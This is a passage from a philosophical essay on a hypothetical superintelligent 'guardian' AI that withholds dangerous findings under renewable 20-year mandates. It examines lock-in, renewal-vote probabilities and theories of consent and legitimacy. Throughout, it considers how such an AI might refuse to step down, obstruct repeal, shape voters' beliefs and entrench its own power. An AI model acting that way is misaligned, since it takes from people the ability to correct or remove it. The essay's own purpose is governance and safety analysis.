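This loss of options can happen without anyone planning it. A virologist who was 35 at the founding is 55 at the first renewal, and by the third, probably nobody who ran a laboratory before the guardian will still be working. Younger scientists can read the old papers, but they will have had little practice handling an outbreak without the guardian's help.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) offers a simple model of why people would let this happen. A user's benefit from handing work to an AI is its success rate divided by the effort of using it, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other users. In an invented example, the AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time at an effort of 1, and a person working alone succeeds 95 per cent of the time at an effort of 2, so the AI scores 0.9 and the person 0.475. Once nearly everyone uses the AI, undetected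 errors spread, people lose the ability to notice them, and the AI's success rate falls to 60 per cent. But if the bonus has grown to 0.3, the AI still scores 0.9. No individual gains by being the only one to stop using it, although everyone might be better off if they all stopped.

Public agencies could decline in a similar way. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions could lose the capacity for long-range planning within decades, even if no one deliberately cuts it, because specialists leave when urgent business keeps interrupting their work. Under a guardian, specialists might instead leave because they had nothing to do.

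Even a well-staffed agency would not know to look for dangers that only the guardian had seen. Replacing the guardian with another AI might also change less than voters hoped. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and political choices that leave lasting traces in later models. A successor that learned biology from the guardian's records could inherit the guardian's mistakes about which discoveries are dangerous.

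At today's lifespans, hardly anyone at the fourth renewal would remember life before the guardian. Hume observed that subjects obey a new ruler at first out of fear and necessity, but gradually come to regard a family of usurpers as their lawful princes. They then consent because they think the ruler already has a right to govern, so their consent can't be what gave him that right.

Mutual trust between people and an AI could also make a mistake permanent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and an AI that learn from each other, so each can mistake its own opinion, repeated by the other, for new evidence. The outcome depends on the number of agents minus one, multiplied by how much people trust the AI and by how much it trusts them. When this product was 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth, but at 1.1 they settled on a false value in all 15 simulations. With 101 agents,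 trust of only 0.1 in each direction brings the product to 1, and larger groups reach it with less trust. Real people can correct such errors with evidence from elsewhere, but under a guardian they would have very little evidence about the withheld findings.

A vote against renewal can take effect only if somebody carries it out. A president who refuses to leave office needs soldiers and officials to keep obeying him. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but could much more easily ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters. If the guardian's own machines did all the policing, nobody else could force it to step down. Its designers could give it the goal of obeying the vote, and it might step down willingly, but voters would not find out whether it would until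 they had voted against renewal.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

Lock-in usually means that a state of affairs has become extremely unlikely ever to be reversed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it slightly differently in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), partly because rulers who could change a system but never will can lock it in just as firmly as rulers who can't. By the same reasoning, a guardian is locked in if voters could remove it at any election but never do.

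Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI at roughly human level would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. An AI that understood the intentions of a constitution's drafters could answer questions they never considered, which the written text can't do. Its owners could store copies of it worldwide and correct errors by comparing them. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of 11 less than once in two billion.

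An AI's goals might still change as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could restart the original version, which had experienced nothing since the founding, and have it check the AIs in use. MacAskill compares this to settling disputes about the US Constitution by summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The institution could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

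A guardian would need that surveillance anyway to do its job. It would also lack most of the weaknesses that brought down earlier regimes. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after 12 years, but a worldwide guardian would have no foreign enemies. It wouldn't grow old and leave a disputed succession, and its soldiers couldn't change sides if they were machines that shared its goals. New technology has often changed people's values and the balance of power, but the guardian's purpose would be to control new technology.

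MacAskill adds that future rulers may be able to design the people they rule. He thinks that most new minds will probably be AIs, and that sufficiently advanced technology might also let parents or governments choose children's preferences. A dictatorship would then not need to repress anyone, because its citizens would sincerely support it. An electorate that the guardian had helped to design could renew it with 95 per cent of the vote in an honest count, so a founding law should keep the guardian well away from choices about future voters' preferences.

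Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They are fairly sure that an institution could preserve its goals as information and that a dominant one could hold off its rivals. They are less sure that anyone could build AIs that have the intended goals and keep them. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they put the chance at 20 per cent or more even on a cautious reading of their arguments. An institution trying to keep its views from changing might have to stop philosophical research, or even all technological progress.

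The economist Robin Hanson is much more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it becomes harder to maintain over time. In *Will World Government Rot?* he suggests that a world government might decay as software, legal codes and empires do, because it would have no competitors to keep it healthy. He cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states grew more fragile with age. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raised a related doubt, arguing that several undying institutions with different values would compete and that natural selection among them would keep the future open.

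The guardian's mandate is to prevent anyone from becoming its rival, so competition can't be relied on to end lock-in. Lock-in could more plausibly end through decay, because resetting an AI to its original state may preserve its goals without keeping it competent in a changed world. But decay would not give power back to the voters. The guardian might lose track of its secrets or stop noticing attacks, which could leave people unprotected on a date nobody had chosen.

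### Why regular votes do not prevent permanence

If a guardian faces a vote every 20 years and the chance of refusal is 20 per cent every time, its chance of being renewed at ten votes in a row, over 200 years, is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, and its chance of being renewed for ever is zero.

But if refusal becomes harder, its probability should fall. Suppose the chance of refusal is 20 per cent at the first vote and then halves each time, to 10 per cent, 5 per cent and so on. The chance of surviving every vote is:

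0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.65

The guardian has about a 65 per cent chance of never losing a renewal vote, although it could lose any one of them. Nearly all the risk comes in the first ten votes, and a guardian that survived those would have about a 99.96 per cent chance of surviving all the rest.

The probability doesn't always have to fall so fast. In the second row of this table, the chance of refusal is 20 per cent divided by the number of the vote:

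| Chance of refusal at successive votes | Survives 10 votes | Survives 100 votes | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% … | 11% | About 1 in 5 billion | 0% |
| 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% … | 54% | 34% | 0% |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% … | 65% | 65% | 65% |

More generally, let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be the chances of refusal at each vote, given that the guardian has won all the earlier ones. If none of these chances is 100 per cent, the guardian has a positive chance of surviving for ever exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite.

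The proof uses the fact that 1 − *p* is at most e^(−*p*) for any *p*, so the chance of surviving a series of votes is at most e raised to minus the sum of their refusal chances. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, then after some vote the remaining refusal chances add up to less than one. The guardian's chance of losing at least one of the later votes can't exceed that total, so it has a positive chance of winning them all. It also has a positive chance of winning the finitely many earlier votes, because none of them was certain to go against it. In the halving case the sum is 0.4, so the chance of survival is between 0.60 and 0.67.

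MacAskill calls something similar "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for 10 years use the time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such steps would take them past a million years. Even if each step had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the rulers would have a 42 per cent chance of getting that far.

To ensure that the guardian is not permanent, the founders would have to keep the chance of refusal from shrinking toward zero. If it never fell below 1 per cent, the guardian would be certain to lose a vote eventually, but that could easily take more than a thousand years. A minimum that low would do little for anyone alive at the founding.

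The chance of refusal may fall because people are happy with the guardian. Pollsters could try to find out by asking voters what they would do if a safe replacement were ready. Suppose the guardian wins its fourth renewal with 70 per cent of the vote, but 45 per cent of all voters say they chose it only because there was no such replacement. Then only 25 per cent of voters have given it more than the acceptance Hume's man gives his captain, whose ship he cannot safely leave.

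### Jefferson's 19 years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation can't bind the next. He first imagined a generation whose members were all born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died 34 years later. They could bind themselves by debts or laws for at most 34 years. Because real people are born and die all the time, he then used a French table of mortality to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of those who had agreed to a law would be gone, and enforcing it would be "an act of force and not of right".

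Jefferson's limit depends on how long people live. If everyone died at exactly 80, half of today's adults would be dead in about 30 years, so a 20-year term would be well within it. But if medicine under the guardian ended ageing, most of the founding voters might never die, and his calculation would set no limit. The better reason for a fixed term would then be that living people learn things and change their minds.

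Jefferson also considered the objection that laws don't need to expire if people can repeal them. He replied that repeal is harder than it sounds, because the people can't assemble themselves, their representatives may be corrupt or unrepresentative, and factions obstruct it. When a law expires by itself, its opponents don't have to overcome these obstacles.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison admired Jefferson's idea but doubted that it would work. He thought a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would stir up factions. If nobody renewed it in time, there would be no government. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over who was to own what afterwards. Jefferson had argued that factions and procedures can block a repeal, and Madison replied that they can equally block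 a renewal that nearly everyone needs.

Madison argued that some obligations should outlast the people who took them on. A debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born, so it is fair for them to help pay it, as long as they don't owe more than they received. A founder could defend the guardian with the same argument. But later generations couldn't tell whether the guardian met that condition without knowing how much danger it had saved them from, and much of the evidence is secret.

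Madison preferred to assume that people assent to established laws unless they actively object. Without an assumption like this, he thought, even majority rule would not bind anyone born after its adoption. Madison's argument is a real problem for Jefferson, but it can't do much to justify the authority of a guardian whose subjects have no safe way to object.

### Which way the default should run

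The mandate could end unless people renew it, or continue unless people end it. The choice of default matters when a vote has no clear result, but not in a simple vote that everyone accepts. Suppose the law requires a majority of all adults to change the default, and 60 per cent of them vote. Whichever side opposed the default would need more than five sixths of the votes cast, so the default would usually stand.

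The default also changes the guardian's incentives. If its mandate continues automatically, the guardian benefits when a vote is late, confusing or impossible to organise, whereas if the mandate expires by default, it has good reason to make sure the vote takes place. Jefferson's argument is therefore stronger for a guardian than for the French debts and laws he had in mind, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at obstructing repeal.

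Madison's fear of a gap is stronger here too. An earthquake or a disputed count could leave the whole world unprotected overnight. The law could avoid this by letting the mandate expire but winding down the guardian's powers over, say, five years, much as American surveillance under Section 702 continued after its legal authority had lapsed. During that time, the guardian could keep blocking attacks but not gain new powers. Extending the five years should require another vote, even in an emergency, because the guardian might otherwise find an emergency each time the period was due to end.

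### Keeping a way out

Shorter terms are the most obvious way to keep refusal possible. With a vote every five years, scientists would have less time to lose their skills between votes. More frequent votes might not increase the risk to the guardian, however. A 5.4 per cent chance of refusal every five years would give it the same long-run prospects as a 20 per cent chance every 20 years. The risk would increase if voters were as willing to refuse at each five-year vote as they had been at each 20-year vote. Suppose the chance of refusal is 20 per cent at each of the first four votes, 10 per cent at each of the next four, and keeps halving every four votes. The guardian's chance of surviving for ever would fall from 65 per cent with 20-year votes to 18 per cent.

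Partial refusals might do more to stop the decline. Voters could, for instance, take back chemistry, where the guardian withholds only 30 of the 140 findings, and leave it in charge of biology. People would regain some experience of managing dangerous research, and voters could see how it went before deciding on the rest. This would be a poor test for anything like easy nukes, since a single failure could leave no chance to try again. The fields might also be impossible to separate if a finding in chemistry helped someone make a pathogen.

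The founders could also require practice handovers. For one month every year, human agencies would do part of the guardian's work while it watched and stepped in only if a real attack got past them. Examiners could test the agencies with 50 harmless simulated attacks. If the agencies caught 20 one year and 46 a few years later, voters would know that ending the guardian's role had become safer. They would learn less about whether the guardian would give up that role if it lost a vote, because it could behave perfectly during an exercise it knew would end in a month.

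The founders could give people some power to enforce the result by leaving something the guardian needs in human hands, such as its electricity or the factories that make its chips. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people can't bring down an institution by refusing to work for it if loyal AIs can do all the work. Under this arrangement, refusing to work could still bring the guardian down. But a small group of terrorists might also be able to switch it off, so it would be sensible to make a shutdown require many people in different countries to act together.

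A replacement would need some of the withheld knowledge too. The founders could make the guardian keep a sealed archive and divide a coded copy among nine custodians, so that any five could read it together but four or fewer would learn nothing, however much computing power they had. If each custodian has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their part during a term, the chance that fewer than five parts survive is about 0.09 per cent. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to sell their part, the chance that at least five would sell is the same. The weakness is that the guardian would write the archive, and nobody could be sure it was complete until they needed it.

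The technology that makes lock-in possible could also protect the vote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. A separate AI could have the sole task of making sure that votes took place and that the guardian obeyed them. Hanson would probably see this as another danger, since he thinks that central powers strong enough to keep humanity's options open could end up closing them. Even if this safeguard worked, it would guarantee only that a vote against renewal took effect, and people who couldn't survive without the guardian would still vote yes.

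### Ending a guardian that was needed

Even if people can remove the guardian, they may have good reason to keep it. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real and that, if it is, going without a guardian would bring a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next 20 years. Voting no then carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the expected number of deaths is 240 million. A replacement that could prevent three catastrophes out of four would reduce the risk to 5 per cent and expected deaths to 60 million.

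These are still terrible numbers, and many people would vote to renew in both cases. But someone who would accept a 5 per cent risk to end the guardian's rule, but not a 20 per cent risk, would change her vote because of the replacement, even though her values and her beliefs about the danger stayed the same.

She might also decide to renew once more and leave when it is safer. That is reasonable if preparations are improving, but if they are getting worse, she and her descendants could follow the same reasoning at every vote and never leave. The law could try to prevent this by ending the mandate automatically whenever the practice handovers failed, but that would remove the guardian exactly when people were least able to manage without it. It would be better to penalize the guardian rather than the public, for example by taking away its right to campaign for renewal or making it pay for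 more human laboratories.

People could also limit the harm of a mistaken refusal by switching the guardian off without destroying it. If attacks began, they could vote to restart a stored copy. The copy's knowledge would be out of date, perhaps by several years, and they would have to trust whoever had been looking after it. They would also need to act quickly, since restarting it wouldn't help people a plague had already killed.

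Other people might try to fill the vacancy first. Hume thought that few events were more terrible than the total dissolution of a government, and that every wise man would then hope for a general with an obedient army to seize power quickly. After a vote against renewal, the first company or country to build another superintelligence might take power as Hume's general would, without having to win a vote.

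## What authority approval can give without knowledge

Hume's general would take power by force, whereas a renewed guardian could point to an election result. How much that result is worth depends on what people do when they vote yes. They might be doing any of these things:

- reporting a judgement that the guardian should stay;
- giving permission for the guardian to treat them in ways that would otherwise wrong them;
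- conferring a right to rule, which would make its orders binding on everybody, including people who voted no.

Suppose the residents of a block of 100 flats vote on whether a security firm should hold keys to every front door, and 60 households say yes. Those households are saying that they think the firm is reliable, and they are also permitting it to enter their flats. Its right to enter the other 40 depends on whether all the residents had already accepted rules that let a majority decide such things.

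### How ignorance affects each use of a vote

A large electorate can judge well even if each voter does only slightly better than chance. By Condorcet's theorem, if each of 10,001 voters has an independent 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks the obstacles to applying this theorem to democracy are fatal. Under a guardian, one obstacle is that voters all rely on a public record the guardian has edited, so their chances of being right aren't independent. Suppose this record points to the right answer in 70 per cent of cases, and each voter has a 60 per cent chance of following it. A large electorate will then follow the record almost every time, so it will be right about 70 per cent of the time whether 10,000 people vote or 4 billion.

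Permission can be valid even when it rests on poor judgement, as when a patient agrees to an operation for a silly reason. When permission is invalid, it is usually because the person asking for it hid something relevant. A voter who knows that the guardian keeps secrets can probably still permit the surveillance and laboratory closures she can see, but it is much less clear that she permits acts she cannot find out about. Her permission also covers only herself, so she can let the guardian search her house but not her neighbour's.

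People elect presidents they know little about, and hardly anyone thinks that ignorance takes away the winner's right to the job. The result counts because the election followed fair rules, and the rules are fair partly because rivals and reporters can look for whatever a candidate would prefer to hide. A guardian that decides which facts anyone may look for makes the vote on its renewal less fair, even if its voters know more than today's voters do.

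### Who consents when humanity votes

Consent theories began with individuals. John Locke held that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. In his theory, a majority can bind the people it outvotes only because each of them agreed to accept majority decisions when they joined the political community.

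The Lockean philosopher A. John Simmons separates the justification of states from their legitimacy. A state is justified if having one is morally better than having none. A particular state is legitimate, meaning it has a right to obedience, only for people who have actually consented to it. By this standard, a guardian that saved a billion lives would be justified but might still have no right to anyone's obedience.

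Imagine a world of 8 billion people, 6 billion of them adults. If 70 per cent of the adults vote and 55 per cent of those say yes, the guardian wins, and the population divides like this:

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Voted yes | 2.3 billion |
| Voted no | 1.9 billion |
| Adults who did not vote | 1.8 billion |
| Too young to vote | 2 billion |

At most 29 per cent of humanity has given permission. Locke's argument that people consent to majority decisions by agreeing to majority rule doesn't cover the rest, because nobody has ever agreed to majority rule by the whole world. The founding vote couldn't supply that agreement, since it would itself bind people who had voted no or stayed away.

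"Humanity consents" might instead mean that humanity acts as a single body, as a company does when its board votes. Philip Pettit (2019) argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a group can become an agent if its members go along with a procedure for settling its purposes and judgements. A founding law could create such a procedure, and most people might accept it after a few elections. It would then make sense to say that humanity had renewed the guardian. But this wouldn't mean that the 1.9 billion had agreed, just as a company's decision to sell a factory doesn't mean that everyone in the company agreed.

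Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought outvoted citizens could see the result as their own will, because the vote had shown them that they were mistaken about what the people as a whole wanted. Pettit explains that Rousseau meant this to hold only if the vote concerned general laws, if citizens voted as members of the people instead of for a faction, and if they were well informed on all the relevant issues. A guardian's electorate can't satisfy the last condition. Someone who lost could reply that it was the majority who were mistaken, because they hadn't seen the evidence, and nobody could show her that she was wrong.

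Dissenters cannot be said to consent to a worldwide guardian by staying in its territory, because, like the man on Hume's ship, they have nowhere else to go. Pettit objects to treating staying as consent even in an ordinary state, since no other country has to let people in, and leaving would not make them free unless they could reach a better regime.

Future people can't consent yet, but a renewal vote treats them better than a permanent mandate would. Pettit considers a state directed by a robot that has no will of its own and is designed to do everything citizens might wish. He objects that unless people can question the arrangement and decide whether to keep it, later generations will live under the will of whoever introduced it. A vote every 20 years gives them that decision, although someone who turns 18 the day after a vote has to wait until she is almost 38.

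### What people could agree to

Because no government gets everyone's consent, many philosophers ask instead what people could reasonably accept. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse using their common human reason. This test applies mainly to the constitution, so citizens don't need to be able to assess every decision made under it.

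That helps the guardian, because people of any religion or party can see why nobody should publish a recipe for a plague, and they can accept this reason for secrecy without knowing the secrets. A rule that allowed the guardian to withhold such recipes would probably pass Rawls's test. The rest of the guardian's constitution would be less likely to pass, because the guardian applies the secrecy rule, decides the doubtful cases and reports on its own performance. A reasonable citizen could object to that without suspecting it of lying. Its defenders could reply that sharing the files with anyone else is too dangerous, but only the guardian has the evidence for this. If independent inspectors could read the files, most of the objection would go away.

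Some later theorists in this tradition require only that reasonable people converge on the same arrangement, each for their own reasons. A parent who fears plagues and a believer who thinks people shouldn't redesign living things might both support closing a laboratory. This makes agreement easier to reach, though each would still need a good reason to trust the guardian to close it.

Goertzel's clause about what people would oppose "if they knew" also relies on hypothetical consent, but for particular acts. Hospitals do something similar when they ask an unconscious patient's family what she would have wanted. The family can remember what she said about such situations, and if she wakes up, she can tell them they got it wrong.

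People under the nanny can't correct it in the same way, because asking whether they approve of suppressing a discovery would reveal it. If the discovery later became harmless, pollsters could ask then, and 40 accurate predictions of people's answers would be good evidence that the nanny understood them well. But by then people would know that the world had survived and that a defence existed, so their answers might differ from what they would have said under threat. Polls would never cover the discoveries that stay dangerous forever.

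The clause "if they knew" is also ambiguous. If everyone knew a recipe for easy nukes, it would be too late to suppress it, so the clause has to mean something like knowing without being able to tell anyone or use the knowledge. Who explains the discovery matters too. If 65 per cent of people would approve after hearing the nanny's explanation and 45 per cent after hearing a critic's, there is no single answer to what people would say if they knew.

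Philosophers disagree about how much hypothetical consent could achieve, even if someone could establish that people would consent. Simmons thinks it shows at most that an arrangement is justified. Cynthia Stark argued in 2000 that it can make a government legitimate but can't create an obligation to obey, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. On her view, the nanny might be entitled to suppress the discovery, but people who had never agreed would have no duty to help the nanny.

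### Being right and being in charge

Joseph Raz's theory requires much less of voters. Under his "service conception", an authority is normally legitimate over someone if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following its orders than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a virologist choosing among 100 experiments, 5 of which would produce something catastrophic, already has an overwhelming reason to avoid those 5. If she would identify 3 of them on her own and the guardian would identify all 5, she does better by obeying it.

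So the guardian could have real authority over her experiments, even if she had voted against it. It would have none over her politics, unless it also made her a better judge of whom to support. Raz's test therefore gives the guardian authority in some areas and not others, which might fit its limited mandate rather well. But under this test the renewal vote only records a judgement. The guardian would keep whatever authority its competence gave it over dangerous biology even if it lost with 40 per cent of the vote, and would gain no more by winning 90 per cent.

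Voters would still need a way to tell whether the guardian passes. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls the service conception the most promising route to legitimacy for AI government. But he points out that people need to compare the system's results with what would have happened otherwise. A superintelligence changes the world so much that this comparison becomes very hard, and it can foresee and shape whatever measures people use to judge it. An authority might still be legitimate without anyone knowing it, but a University of St Andrews thesis, *Consent, Epistemic Equity and a Revised Theory of Legitimacy* (2021), argues that Raz's theory implicitly relies on consent, and that an authority must meet certain epistemic conditions before its subjects can validly consent.

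Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself give anyone authority over others. "You might be correct", he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He thinks a claim to expertise can support authority only if it is acceptable to every qualified point of view, meaning roughly every view that isn't crazy or vicious. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) applies this to giving economists extra votes. Even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, so nobody can expect everyone to accept their rule.

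The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". His reply is stronger for a superintelligence than for economists. After it had cured a few hundred diseases, it would be unreasonable to deny that it knew more biology than anyone else. But a reasonable citizen could still doubt that it was honest about the findings it withheld, or impartial about its own future. Estlund's objection would then rest on doubts about the guardian's honesty instead of its competence.

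### Refusing when one ought to agree

Another of Estlund's ideas, normative consent, might help the guardian more. Consent theorists accept that bad consent is sometimes null. *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* lists being informed and free from coercion among its examples of what consent needs. Estlund suggests that refusal can be null too. If refusing someone's authority would be morally wrong, the refusal has no effect, and the person who refused is under that authority just as if she had agreed.

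Estlund imagines a place without criminal courts, where some people devise something like a jury system. He thinks it would be wrong for the others to refuse its authority, largely because juries are decent at finding the truth and people can see this from every qualified point of view. A guardian's supporters could similarly argue that if a no vote would let someone kill a billion people, it is surely wrong to vote no, and those who do are bound by the guardian's authority anyway.

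But the public must be able to see that the procedure helps find the truth, and much of the guardian's truth-finding value is hidden from them. It is also unclear when a refusal would be wrong. Suppose a careful voter studies everything available, concludes that the guardian has exaggerated, and votes against renewal, but the guardian was telling the truth. If we judge her vote by the hidden facts, the guardian has authority over her for reasons she could not have discovered. If we judge it by the evidence she had, she did nothing wrong, and her refusal stands. The more evidence the guardian withholds, the more often a sensible person could refuse it without being at fault.

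Estlund also finds normative consent plausible only as a basis for the duty to obey, not for coercion or other invasive acts. So even if it justified the guardian's authority, it might oblige a biologist to stop an experiment without entitling the guardian to break into her laboratory or read her messages. A guardian that could only give orders could not stop a terrorist who ignored them.

Several critics reject normative consent. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that it has too few of the virtues of real consent to create political obligations. Hall, in a thesis at Arizona State University, adds that if it did work, it would bind people to whichever procedure finds the truth best, which might not be democratic. That conclusion is awkward for Estlund, and a guardian could use it to claim authority without holding a vote.

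Maring (2022), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, describes a scene common in zombie films. A group faces a problem too big for any one person, and someone with the will and vision to lead seizes control and begins giving orders. The others ought to do what she tells them because she is telling them to do the right things. On some views, this can give her authority even though nobody has granted it. Maring argues that all of these views fail. It seems possible to explain the others' duty without assuming that she has any special right. For example, a laboratory ought to destroy a terribly dangerous virus because of what the virus could do, even if the warning comes from a cleaner who has no authority there.

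### Where people's assent comes from

The guardian could qualify as legitimate much more easily under Amanda Greene's theory of "quality assent". As Rossi (2020) explains in *Review of Jack Knight & Melissa Schwartzberg, eds, NOMOS LXI*, a regime is legitimate on this theory if enough of its subjects judge that being subject to it has some value, and if those judgements are compatible with its claim to provide basic security for everyone. Support from someone who hoped the guardian would let a hated minority die would not count.

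The guardian could pass this test easily. Suppose 55 per cent of voters choose renewal, and another 30 per cent vote no but agree that protection from plagues has some value. Then 85 per cent might assent in Greene's sense. The test measures something real, because living under a ruler that nearly everyone sees some value in is very different from living under one that most people hate. But "some value" is a low bar that even a prison could meet, since a prisoner might see some value in its heating.

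Bernard Williams agreed that security comes first, but thought a state must also justify how it provides security. He added, in a passage Rossi quotes, that acceptance "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that it is meant to justify. If a guardian closed the laboratories that might have shown its warnings to be exaggerated, and people then voted for it because of those warnings, their votes would not help justify its power. Selective evidence and persuasive conversation would raise the same doubt, at least when the guardian used its power to keep people from hearing other views.

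A guardian could reply that every good government produces acceptance by governing well. If people support the guardian because it cured their children, its power helped to produce their support, but nobody would call that a trick. So Williams's principle needs a narrower reading, perhaps that acceptance doesn't count when a ruler produces it by controlling what people can find out. On that reading, only some of the votes for the guardian would count. If it won its second renewal with 70 per cent of the vote, nobody could tell how many people had voted for it because of the cures and how many because of a danger they couldn't check.

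Greene rejects Williams's condition because acceptance based on false or manipulated beliefs can still be correct. A person might accept a good regime for bad reasons. Rossi grants this, but asks how likely a regime is to brainwash its citizens into a correct acceptance, and why anyone should take the risk. This seems the right question to ask about a guardian. Its voters may be correct to accept it, but if it has shaped their beliefs, their acceptance is little evidence that they are.

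*Critical Responsiveness* points out that scholars have often treated why people assent to power and whether they have reason to as separate questions. Under Williams's principle, whether people have reason to assent depends partly on why they do. That puts a heavy burden on a guardian that also does much of the world's research, because it might be the only one able to find out why people voted as they did.

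### Living under a good master

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if they never use it. He quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, who said that someone who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave. So benefits can't make a ruler legitimate, however large. Virtue can't either, because even a virtuous ruler might be corrupted or have a moment of weakness, and everyone's freedom would depend on that not happening.

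Pettit calls it fantastical to suppose that a human ruler's virtue could never fail. If a guardian's designers said they had achieved such virtue by building a system whose goals could not change, citizens would have to take their word for it. Even with fixed goals, the guardian would constantly have to use discretion to decide which of two uncertain discoveries was more dangerous, or how long a laboratory should stay closed, and people would still depend on its decisions.

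Pettit thinks someone can interfere with you without dominating you. Suppose you keep taking weekend trips you can't afford, so you give a friend your passport and tell her to return it only at a week's notice. When she refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, she is interfering on your terms. This is the best model for a secrecy rule that people have chosen for themselves. But you know what your friend is holding, and after a week you find out whether she has kept her promise. The guardian holds things that people can't describe, and it may never return some of them.

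A state can meet Pettit's standard without everyone's agreement if citizens share equally in controlling it, through a system of influence that everyone can use and is ready to accept. Their control must also be effective enough that people who lose can put an unwelcome decision down to tough luck. If the guardian closes a laboratory, the director could perhaps do that if independent judges had read the file and upheld the closure. If nobody independent has seen the file, she has good reason to wonder whether her research threatened humanity or only the guardian. A yes-or-no vote every 20 years gives her almost no control over such decisions, so the guardian fails Pettit's test.

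This verdict affects how dissenters may resist. Pettit thinks that people who oppose a legitimate state should work within its system, by voting, going to court, protesting, or breaking the law openly and accepting the punishment. If the state is illegitimate, they may try to replace the whole regime, unless that would do too much damage. Replacing a guardian that withholds 140 dangerous discoveries might well do too much damage. Dissenters could then have a strong duty not to overthrow it, even though it had no right to rule them.

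### Rost's six tests

Rost examines almost the same arrangement as the twenty-year guardian. A superintelligent system has a limited mandate under a constitution, and lower levels of government keep everything else. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and people must periodically reauthorise it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any of them. On four of the six, he finds what he calls structural failures, which would persist however engineers built the system.

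His explanation is that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can normally follow a ruler's reasons, notice bad performance and argue back. When the gap is extreme, they lose all three abilities together, and linked checks protect people far less well than independent ones. Three independent checks that each miss one abuse in five will all miss the same abuse only once in 125, but if they depend on the same ability and always fail together, they will miss one abuse in five.

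Rost distinguishes reasoning that outsiders can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. He argues that only the second kind makes legitimacy fail structurally. People could understand the withheld findings, so much of his argument about legitimacy doesn't apply here. The findings are closer to another of his cases, COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit new crimes. Its developer kept its workings a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, but only as one source of information among others and with warnings about its limits.

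Even there, secrecy was hard to remedy because the court could not compel disclosure. Researchers could still compare the program's predictions of crime with those of other methods, and one study found that it did no better than untrained volunteers. Outsiders can't test the guardian this way, because if it succeeds there are no catastrophes to count. Disclosing what the guardian withholds would also do far more harm than revealing a trade secret.

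The guardian's decisions may combine both kinds of obscurity. A biologist could understand a withheld pathogen. She might not be able to follow the guardian's forecast of how soon someone would rediscover it, which could rest on a model of everything that the world's laboratories were doing. Rost's tests would then come out roughly as follows:

| Test | Rost's verdict | If people could understand the withheld findings |
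|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess the reasons for its rule? | Structural failure that needs new theory | Inspectors could assess the findings, but perhaps not the forecasts |
| Accountability: does it have to answer for its conduct? | Depends on technical progress | Better, if someone independent reads the files |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress | Little change |
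| Non-domination: can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory | Some help from inspectors, but it could still overpower people |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix | Inspectors could object when it exceeded its mandate |
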